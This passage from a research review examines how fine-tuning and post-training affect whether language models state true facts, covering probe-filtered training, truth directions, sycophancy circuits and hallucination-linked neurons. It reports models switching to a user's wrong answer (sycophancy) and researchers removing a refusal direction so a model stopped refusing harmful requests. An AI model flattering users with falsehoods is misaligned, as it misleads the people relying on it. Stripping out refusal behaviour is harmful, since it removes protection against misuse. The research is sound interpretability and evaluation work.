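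Dang and colleagues provide the best evidence that known facts survive fine-tuning on new ones. They trained a model on new facts, then on a small batch of facts it already knew. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model's accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in from the start worked less well. The final batch concerned different people from those in the test, so it could not have retaught the tested answers, and it should not have restored them if the earlier training had erased them.

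But that run lasted only three epochs by default, and some facts may be permanently lost under the much longer training that Kaplan and colleagues used. A completion test before and after training would help distinguish the two cases.

The interference result does not refute the guessing-habit account for questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only answers the model already had. On questions it could never answer, the model can either guess or abstain, and Kang and colleagues showed that the labels on unfamiliar training examples strongly influence which it does. Gekhman and colleagues' remedy fits both accounts. When they relabelled the Unknown examples "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer held at 61.8% to the end of training. The new labels removed the reward for guessing, but they also removed the new facts that could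 have interfered with old ones.

Models can also start guessing before any fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues' models made confident, wrong predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in it. Later training can strengthen that tendency or teach the model to abstain, and it can also undo "I don't know" answers that a model has already learned.

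## Fine-tuning on claims the model already believes

If unfamiliar facts in the training text make a model less accurate, one remedy is to train it only on claims it could already make. The first methods built specifically for factuality already came close to this, because they relied mostly on text that language models had written.

### Learning from a model's own answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) started from evidence that models have internal signs of uncertainty, and asked whether training could teach a model to use them. They sampled ten short biographies of each person from Llama-1 7B, scored each one for truthfulness, formed every possible pair, and marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as better.

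The first scoring method uses one model to split a biography into single claims and another to check each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that pass. The second method uses no outside source. It turns each claim into a question, has the base model answer it 20 times, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one as the model's confidence.

Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers the loss

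loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Both answers come from the model or a close relative, so training mostly moves probability between things the model could already write.

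Tian and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write biographies of people held out of training. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model made 13.5 true and 6.5 false claims per biography. With preference pairs ranked by fact-checks, it made 19.3 true and 2.8 false claims. With pairs ranked by the model's own confidence, it made 11.7 true and 3.5 false claims. Only the confidence result fits the idea that the model simply says less, since true and false claims both fell.

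The extra true claims are unlikely to be newly stored facts, since the training pairs were about other people. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's post-trained version of the model, already made 21.4 true claims per biography, so the model could evidently retrieve that many. When Tian and colleagues applied fact-check training to the Chat version, true claims fell slightly, to 20.0, and false ones fell from 6.3 to 4.4. Whether this training adds true claims therefore seems to depend on how much the model left out before.

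In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared training a model on its own text with training it on more accurate text. They trained Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The same model wrote some of the training biographies with access to retrieved documents, which raised the share of true claims in its text from 39.1% to 55.4%.

| Training of Llama-2 7B | True claims (%) | True / false claims per biography |
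|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on its own text | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted text | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own text, ranked by fact-checks | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-assisted text to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Models trained on the more accurate text were less accurate. The effect is small for SFT and very large for DPO. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the retrieved documents contained facts the model lacked. The model in the last row made about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and the whole increase was in false claims, which fits this explanation. It seems to have learned to write in more detail without having the facts it needed.

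Their full method, FLAME, trains a model on human answers to requests that need no facts and on the model's own answers to requests that do, then adds preference pairs for factuality. On Llama-2 70B, it gave 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims per biography, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 for standard training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an independent reproduction, with substitutes for parts that Lin and colleagues did not release. The reproduction confirmed the gain in accuracy but contradicted the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The reproduction team also trained a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with FLAME and four other factuality methods. Apart from two results on long answers, none significantly improved on the original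 model on any of four datasets.

### Two sources and two filters

FLAME's pilot changed the source of the training text and its accuracy at the same time. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) varied the source and the filtering method separately. They fine-tuned three post-trained models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, book and film plot summaries, or explanations of medical terms. The training text was either human-written text from Wikipedia or text sampled from the model itself, ten times per subject.

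A language model split each text into single claims, and one of two filters removed doubtful ones. The document filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, judged that the Wikipedia text supported it. All claims in human-written text were assumed to pass this filter. The probe filter ran each claim through the model being fine-tuned and applied a linear probe to the activations at a middle layer. Newman and colleagues say that a model "believes" a claim if this probe classified it as true.

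Another model then merged the surviving claims into a paragraph. If no claim survived, the training text became a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person.

The probe needed some outside supervision. Newman and colleagues fitted it to MiniCheck's verdicts on a separate group of subjects, which for biographies was 250 people. None of them appeared in the training set or the 932-person test set, so the probe could not pass on facts about anyone in the test.

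The probe also rejected more claims than the document filter did. This would have made the probe's training texts shorter, and length affects accuracy. So for each subject, the researchers counted the claims left under all four combinations of source and filter, and cut every version to the smallest count. They kept the claims that the filter scored highest or, for unfiltered human text, the first ones.

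Each cell below gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported in answers about held-out subjects.

| Model and domain | No fine-tuning | Human text | Human text, probe | Own text, random | Own text, documents | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
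| Llama-2, biographies | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-2, plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma, medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2, medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

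(The dash marks a case in which the probe rejected every human-written claim.)

Fine-tuning on the model's own text, filtered using the probe, gave the best result in all nine rows, though in one by only 0.1 points. On average, it beat fine-tuning on the same text filtered using documents by 4.8 points. Fine-tuning on human-written plot summaries, which were entirely accurate by the study's standard, left Gemma and Llama-2 worse at plots than they were without fine-tuning.

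Fine-tuning on the probe-filtered text worked better even though that text contained more errors. Wikipedia supported only 64–86% of the claims in it, depending on the model and domain. The real gap in accuracy is probably somewhat smaller, because a Wikipedia page can omit true facts and MiniCheck sometimes rejects correct but vague claims.

Lucky guesses could explain why less accurate text works better. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 rest on correct stored facts and 40 are guesses, ten of them right. The document filter keeps the 70 true claims, including the ten lucky guesses, and training on those guesses rewards guessing. A perfect probe for stored knowledge would keep only the 60. The real probes were far from perfect, but they may still have removed more guesses than the document filter did. The probe's advantage was generally largest for people and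 plots that appear rarely in a large sample of web text, where a model presumably guesses most. Medical terms did not show this pattern.

### Counting true claims

A higher percentage of true claims doesn't mean more true claims. Before training, Mistral's biographies averaged 63.1 claims, of which 29.6% were supported. After training on its own probe-filtered text, they averaged 10.5 claims, of which 76.6% were supported. That gives roughly

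before: 0.296 × 63.1 ≈ 19 true claims and 44 false ones per answer

after: 0.766 × 10.5 ≈ 8 true claims and 2.5 false ones per answer

Abstention also rose, from 1.2% to 29.3%, and these averages exclude abstentions. With abstentions included, true claims per question fell from about 18 to about 6, and false claims fell from about 44 to fewer than 2.

Multiplying the average share of true claims by the average number of claims gives only a rough count of true claims per answer, because long answers may be less accurate than short ones. For example, one answer might have 10 claims, all true, and another 40 claims, 10 of them true. The average share is then 62.5% and the average length is 25 claims, which multiply to 15.6 true claims per answer, when the real average is 10. The starting figure of 19 could be too high for this reason, though an error large enough to remove the whole drop seems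 unlikely.

Llama-2 showed the same pattern. Its true claims per question fell from about 25 to 7 on biographies, from 23 to 5 on medical terms and from 10 to 5 on plots. However, the length matching caused much of this drop. Training on texts cut to the smallest of four counts taught the models to write short answers. A procedure that kept more claims might have preserved more true ones.

Mistral's plot summaries are an exception. Before fine-tuning, they contained about 1.4 true claims out of 10. Afterward they contained about 5.5 out of 7.7, although the model also began to abstain on a third of the titles. When trained on biographies alone, Mistral still wrote plot summaries of about 10 claims and abstained on only 2.5% of titles, but about 6 of the claims were true. The low starting score may partly reflect something odd about the model's answers before fine-tuning. If the scores are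 taken at face value, though, saying less can't explain this last improvement, and biographies can't have taught the model the plots.

Newman and colleagues also tested TriviaQA, where each answer contains a single claim, so neither length nor averaging gets in the way.

| Per 100 TriviaQA questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Mistral, after | 56 | 23 | 22 |
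| Llama-2, before | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-2, after | 25 | 14 | 61 |

Both models lost more right answers than wrong ones. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only 3–5 points, so their abstentions were only slightly better targeted than random ones. The document filter also did slightly better than the probe on this task. Even if the probe helps on biographies, it adds little when the model cannot choose which claim to make.

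### How much the probe contributes

Newman and colleagues also trained models on the same number of the models' own claims, chosen at random, to find out how much of the gain comes from short, self-generated text. The results per answer for Mistral's biographies were as follows.

| Training text | Supported (%) | Claims | True | False | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 | 18.7 | 44.4 | 1.2 |
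| Own text, random claims | 53.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 28.5 |
| Own text, document filter | 69.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 27.6 |
| Own text, probe filter | 76.6 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 29.3 |

The random selection accounts for about 24 points of the 47-point gain, and the probe accounts for the other 23. With the probe, the model abstained almost as often as without it and gave slightly shorter answers, but those answers contained about one more true claim and three fewer false ones. The model was therefore choosing better claims as well as making fewer.

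However, the random control still depended partly on what the model knew, because it kept as many claims for each person as had survived the filters. People the model knew little about would still have got short texts or refusals, so some of the control's 24 points may come from that and not from brevity alone. The share of points from random selection also varies a lot between models and domains. It was 11 of 34 for Llama-2's biographies and 7 of 34 for Mistral's medical entries.

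### Beliefs or safe phrasing

The probe might be choosing the kinds of claims that are usually true rather than claims the model represents as true. When the two filters disagreed, the claims only the probe accepted were shorter and vaguer. For example, only the probe accepted that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer published books and that he died, while only the document filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle.

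The trained models picked up this style. One biography read, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two raters scored 100 of the trained Mistral model's biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy. The average was 0.95, or 1.15 without the 17 abstentions. The untrained model's biographies were consistently detailed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) distinguishes factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, from factual recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer covers. The Wentzel sentence has perfect precision but almost no recall, so the drop from 19 true claims to 8 probably understates how much information the answers lost.

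Choosing vague claims is still a form of selection, but the probe could have selected them based on wording alone. Newman and colleagues report no wording-only baseline like Garg's.

### Training on claims the model can recall

Filtering by recall avoids this problem because it tests the model's answers rather than its activations. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took human-written answers to 3,468 general requests and tested each factual claim on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model they planned to train. They turned each claim into five questions and sampled two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if the model gave an answer implying it on at least two questions and an answer contradicting it on no more than two. A larger model then rewrote the human answers to remove the unknown claims, which made up about a fifth of the factual claims.

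When the trained model wrote biographies of 500 people, 56.2% of its claims were supported, compared with 36.0% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers. However, it made about half as many supported claims (2,561 compared with 5,061), and refusals rose from 4 to 252. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more conservative response policy, not better factual writing at equal coverage.

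The biographies the model did write still had about ten supported claims each, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8 each. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, since the model now refused mostly in cases where ordinary fine-tuning had led to hallucination. Even so, most of the loss in true claims came from refusals rather than shorter answers.

A milder filter, which Becker and colleagues took from earlier work, kept claims to which the model assigned a high enough probability. With this filter, the number of supported claims was almost unchanged, at 5,043, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100, and there were only three refusals. This is good evidence that training can remove false claims without removing true ones. Training on the model's own unfiltered text, as in FLAME's first stage, gave no gain (34.0%), which fits Newman and colleagues' finding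 that the filter matters as well as the source.

### What changed in the model

These gains probably don't come from newly stored facts. The tested subjects were held out of training, and the model itself wrote the most successful training text in Newman and colleagues' study. The gains also carried over between domains. After training only on plots, Mistral wrote biographies that were 68.6% supported, close to the 76.6% it reached after training on biographies, though it abstained more often (44.5%).

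The results are consistent with the model getting better at selecting claims it already represents as true and abstaining more often. Better recall may also contribute. The model chooses what to mention in a biography, so an extra true fact could mean that it recalled something it hadn't before, or that it stated a fact it could already recall instead of guessing.

Newman and colleagues used probes only to choose the training text, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs. They did not compare probe readings from before and after fine-tuning, which would help show whether the model's truth signal changed. Asking the fine-tuned model directly about facts it now leaves out, such as where von Raumer was a professor, would also help. If it answers correctly, it still knows the fact and has only stopped mentioning it.

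## Base and post-trained models compared from the inside

Comparing a model's internals before and after training shows more directly what the training changed. Most such comparisons cover general post-training, which aims at helpfulness and safety as well as accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about factuality fine-tuning. They do show which internal features tend to survive further training and which change.

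### Where a fact affects the answer

Du and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They compared each of two open base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with its developer's finished assistant, called Instruct, and with a version trained further with supervised fine-tuning only.

They first asked whether post-training moves the places where a stored fact affects the answer. To find these places they used causal tracing, which needs a true and a false statement that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model sees four labelled examples and then judges the statement TRUE or FALSE. The method has three passes:

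1. The model processes the true statement about Paris, and the researchers save its activations at every layer and token.
2. The model processes the false statement about Seattle, and they save those activations too.
3. The model processes the Seattle statement again, but the researchers replace its activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones from the Paris statement.

They repeat the third pass for every combination of layer and token, and each time they record

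M = log( P(TRUE) ÷ P(FALSE) )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the Seattle statement a 0.05 probability of being TRUE and 0.95 of being FALSE, so M is about −2.9. If swapping in the activations for "Paris" at layer 5 raises the probability of TRUE to 0.9, M rises to about 2.2, so those activations carry information that decides the answer. If a swap somewhere else leaves M at −2.9, the activations there don't matter for this fact.

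Averaging M over many pairs gives a map of influential positions. In both the base and post-trained models, the swap mattered at the subject, the object and the last token. (The word "France" is the same in both statements, but its activations differ because they depend on the words before it.)

For Llama, the correlation between the base model's map and a post-trained model's map ranged from 0.98 to above 0.99 across seven sets of statements. One set contained facts from the fine-tuning data, and its correlations were also above 0.99, so the map stayed stable even for facts used in post-training.

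Mistral gave similar results except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation between the base model and the supervised version was −0.08. The supervised version already gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so the swap could change little. The test also used only 15 pairs.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own range and set the lower half of that range to zero. Two models could therefore have matching maps even if the swap had a much larger effect in one of them. The scaled maps, which run from 0 to 1, also differed by as much as 0.5 at single positions.

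The maps also can't show whether the content of a fact has changed. If fine-tuning taught a model that a town belonged to a different country, the new fact could affect the answer at the same positions as the old one. Causal tracing replaces activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it finds where the model uses a fact and not where the weights store it, although Du and colleagues call these positions storage locations.

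Du and colleagues moved activations between the models to learn more about what the activations contain. Activations from the base model nearly always changed the post-trained model's verdict as its own activations would have, but activations from the post-trained model often failed to change the base model's verdict. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

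This is their best evidence that the representation of the facts changes in some way, but they present it only as heat maps, so it is hard to say how much. Some of the new representations may also concern the task, such as how to judge a statement in the required format, rather than the facts.

### The truthfulness direction mostly survives

Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction in each version of the models, using the difference-of-means formula described earlier. The directions from the base and post-trained models had high cosine similarity. To test whether the directions were interchangeable, the researchers built a probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They then added or subtracted the direction from the activations to try to reverse the model's verdict. The steering scores below run from 0 (no effect) to 1 (certainty of the opposite verdict).

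| Test statements (Llama Instruct) | Accuracy, own probe (%) | Accuracy, base model's probe (%) | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
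| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points worse than Instruct's own probe to 3.8 points better. In Mistral, the range was 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better. There is no obvious reason for a probe from another model to do better, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

Steering transferred just as well. Subtracting the base model's direction made Llama Instruct label "The city of Paris is in France" as false with near certainty.

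### The refusal direction changes

The same approach gave a very different result for refusals of harmful requests. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction from its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model's direction had little similarity to those of the post-trained models.

Llama Instruct normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, and adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them.

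The change was larger in some models than in others. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base model's direction only lowered refusals from 98% to 87%. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction to Llama's supervised version also made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

The refusal result strengthens the evidence that the truthfulness direction is stable, because it shows that these tests can detect a change when there is one. It provides little evidence about abstention, since a model may use different mechanisms to decline harmful requests and to decline questions it can't answer.

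### Truth under pressure from a user

Those tests involved no pressure to agree with someone. Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes did barely better than chance under such pressure, also asked whether post-training contributes to this failure.

Some earlier studies found one truth direction that works across many topics, while others found that probes fail when the topic changes. Ying and colleagues argue that general and topic-specific directions exist in the same model. They trained a probe on all their domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain.

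They then trained new probes on what was left, one domain at a time. These probes still separated true from false in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. A probe for simple facts can therefore transfer well from a base model to its post-trained version even if the directions for other kinds of truth have changed.

Each sycophantic falsehood came from a multiple-choice science or mathematics question that a model answered twice. The second prompt added a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer, and the example was kept if the model switched to that answer. The matching honest example used the same biography and question, but the user named the model's original choice. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement.

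Ying and colleagues report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe orders three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false items above true ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, which helps when training has shifted all the scores up or down.

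Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the post-trained versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59, so post-training removed at least half of their advantage over guessing. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the result depends partly on how one fits the probe.

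The post-trained 70-billion-parameter model still represented whether it had abandoned its original answer, but in a form that probes for ordinary truth no longer detected well. Probes trained on the sycophancy data separated its honest and sycophantic answers almost perfectly, and a probe trained on all domains also worked well. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in representation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. They did not test this, and a change in behaviour could also have caused the change in representation.

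Their work also offers a warning about comparing directions by cosine similarity. Across pairs of domains, ordinary cosine similarity predicted probe transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56). A version that counts each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it did far better (R² = 0.98):

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb ÷ √( aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb )

Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which measures how their components vary together. By this standard, the low cosine similarity between refusal directions would be weak evidence on its own, but the failed interventions in Du and colleagues' study make it credible.

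### Steering a verdict and steering recall

In the steering test by Ying and colleagues mentioned earlier, a general truth direction made results slightly worse, while most domain-specific directions improved them slightly. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of each right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

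Steering along the general direction shrank this ratio by about 7% (an average log change of −0.07), while steering along the domain-specific directions increased it by about 5% (+0.05). The effects were smallest where the model favored the wrong answer, so this steering mostly changed how strongly the model favored answers it already had right.

These effects are tiny compared with the reversals Du and colleagues produced. The comparison is rough because the studies steered different layers with different directions. The tasks also differ, since judging a statement requires a verdict on a claim already in the prompt, while answering a question requires the model to retrieve the fact. A direction can control the verdict without helping retrieval. Ying and colleagues also suspect that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did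 even more harm.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) later showed how a user's opinion interferes with retrieval. They studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. They replaced the last token's activations, layer by layer, with those from a run without the opinion. The opinion began to affect the outcome around layer 12, before the model started retrieving an answer at layer 17.

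A few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, carried most of this early signal. Replacing the output of four of them cut sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. The heads seem to pass on which option the user prefers rather than the fact that option names, because their output had little effect when Chen and colleagues moved it to an unrelated question.

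The base model already had both the opinion heads and the heads that retrieve answers. Post-training strengthened the opinion heads and left the retrieval heads almost unchanged. Because a base model has no fixed notion of a user, the researchers had to replace the user's opinion with a bare assertion such as "The answer is (B)". With that qualification, the result suggests that post-training can make a model state more falsehoods without damaging its ability to retrieve the facts.

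### When the answer ignores the truth signal

Post-training can also improve how a model uses what it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' TRUE-or-FALSE answers in six pairs of base and post-trained models. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, each with a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false counterpart. The table shows Laubrock's sensitivity scores (d′) converted to AUROC. For the answers, AUROC measures how often the model leans more towards TRUE for the true statement than for the false one.

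| Model | Probe, base → post-trained | Answers, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.27 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every base model, yet four of the six gave answers that did not fully reflect this. The base version of Apertus even leaned the wrong way. Post-training brought the answers into line with the probes. (The Gemma base models gave little probability to either TRUE or FALSE, so their starting scores are less reliable.)

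On simple statements about a wide range of facts, post-training had much less to correct. OLMo 2's answers scored 0.90 both before and after post-training, while its probe scored 0.94 before and 0.93 after. Laubrock concludes that post-training improved answers where they fell short of what the model represented, but not where the model's knowledge was the limit. In OLMo 3, both scores fell slightly on these facts, which may mean that post-training weakened the signal the probe reads.

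The negation results also qualify the claim that the truthfulness direction is preserved. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it scored 0.18 and 0.16, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 and 0.98. Du and colleagues left the negated sets out of their probe-transfer tests, so they could not have seen this change.

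To find where the improvement occurs, Laubrock copied activations from fine-tuned models into base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement's own tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though all later layers were still the base model's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, in a form the base model could already use. In the other three models tested this way, the statement's own activations contributed less, and from the middle layers onwards the tokens after the statement carried the improvement.

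### Neurons that predict hallucination

All these probes combine thousands of activations. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a few individual neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers that a feed-forward block computes before producing its output.

For each of six post-trained models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model got right in all ten samples and 1,000 that it got wrong in all ten. They then measured each neuron's contribution while the model produced the answer:

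contribution = size of the neuron's part of the block's output ÷ size of the whole output

Finally, they trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight, and the researchers named these H-Neurons, for hallucination-associated neurons. On new trivia answers, the classifiers detected hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for equal numbers of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, accuracy reached 97% in one model but was 43%, worse than guessing, in Llama-3.1-8B.

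Gao and colleagues then applied the same classifiers, without retraining them, to the base models. AUROC was above chance for all six models on three datasets, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on trivia. In most models, post-training had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise in pre-training and that post-training changes them little.

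Gao and colleagues also raised and lowered the neurons' activity. Raising it generally made models more willing to accept false premises, adopt misleading information, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers infer that the neurons promote compliance with whatever the user seems to want, and that hallucination is one result.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), re-examined these claims in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection held up in both models, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96 on biomedical questions, 0.81 and 0.74 on trivia, and 0.63 and 0.61 on a set of general web questions.

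The evidence that particular neurons are responsible was weaker. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Refitting the classifier on resampled data therefore selected noticeably different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Yet classifiers trained on one dataset had AUROC above chance on the others. The signal seems to be real but spread over groups of correlated neurons.

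Cavus and colleagues also silenced the selected neurons. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they silenced random neurons from the same layers. The medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, but silencing random neurons changed it more, raising it to 50.4%. The drops from silencing the selected neurons were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that these neurons control hallucination. They are also hard to interpret because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that declined more often would have lost accuracy even if it made fewer false claims.

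Cavus and colleagues did not test base models, so their findings do not weaken the evidence that the signal predates post-training. The evidence from weight changes is now weaker, however, because if the selected neurons merely represent larger groups, their stable weights reveal little about whether post-training changed the rest of each group.

### How far the results apply to factuality training

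Du and colleagues tested plain statements, while Ying and colleagues tested answers given to a user who had already named an answer. Their findings about whether post-training preserves a model's representation of truth therefore do not necessarily conflict. Post-training can keep the representation of truth for plain statements usable while changing how it relates to the one for answers to such users. The negation results are consistent with this, since the truth was readable inside the model throughout, while its answers and some of the representations behind them changed.

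These tests could miss the loss of individual facts. They average over hundreds of statements, many about well-known cities or basic science, so losing a few obscure facts would barely change the averages. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts did the most damage to answers that the model held weakly, and such answers are probably rare in these datasets.

The results may not hold for every model either. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more strongly, especially under negation. Most of the models compared here have 4 to 12 billion parameters, so stability could be more common in larger models. However, the sycophancy result also appeared at 70 billion.

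General post-training has many goals, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't show which goal caused a change. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model only for factuality and repeat the measurements on the facts for which its answers changed.

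## Training a model to decline, and training that undoes it

One easily isolated effect of post-training is that the model declines some questions its base version would have answered with a guess. This is the simplest form of output gating. It depends on a signal inside the model that the fact is missing, and that signal seems to exist before anyone trains the model to decline.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

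In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked base versions of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They excluded the rest.

They then searched the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions picked from a very large dictionary. Each direction, called a latent, often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. For every latent, Ferrando and colleagues computed

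separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and the reverse for latents that mark known names. They kept the latents whose worst score across the four kinds of name was highest, which rules out a latent that only detects obscure films. The best ones sat in the middle layers. One fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and its counterpart fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

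Ferrando and colleagues next added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined some of these questions, but with the direction added it declined almost all of them. The added vector was about twice the usual size of the activations at that layer. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, which is stronger evidence that the model normally relies on it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Since the latents came from the base model, they infer that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

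Strengthening the "unknown" latent also affected recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and these heads attended less to the name, even when the model knew it well. Gating and recall are therefore not fully separate in this model. Pushing a model to decline could also make facts harder to retrieve, so it is worth checking what the model answers when it cannot decline.

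### Declining by default

A 2025 circuit analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model from Anthropic, suggests that recognising a name stops the model from declining to answer. Asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant feed into this group, so declining appears to be the default. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it answered "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-name features made it name a sport for Batkin too, apparently at random.

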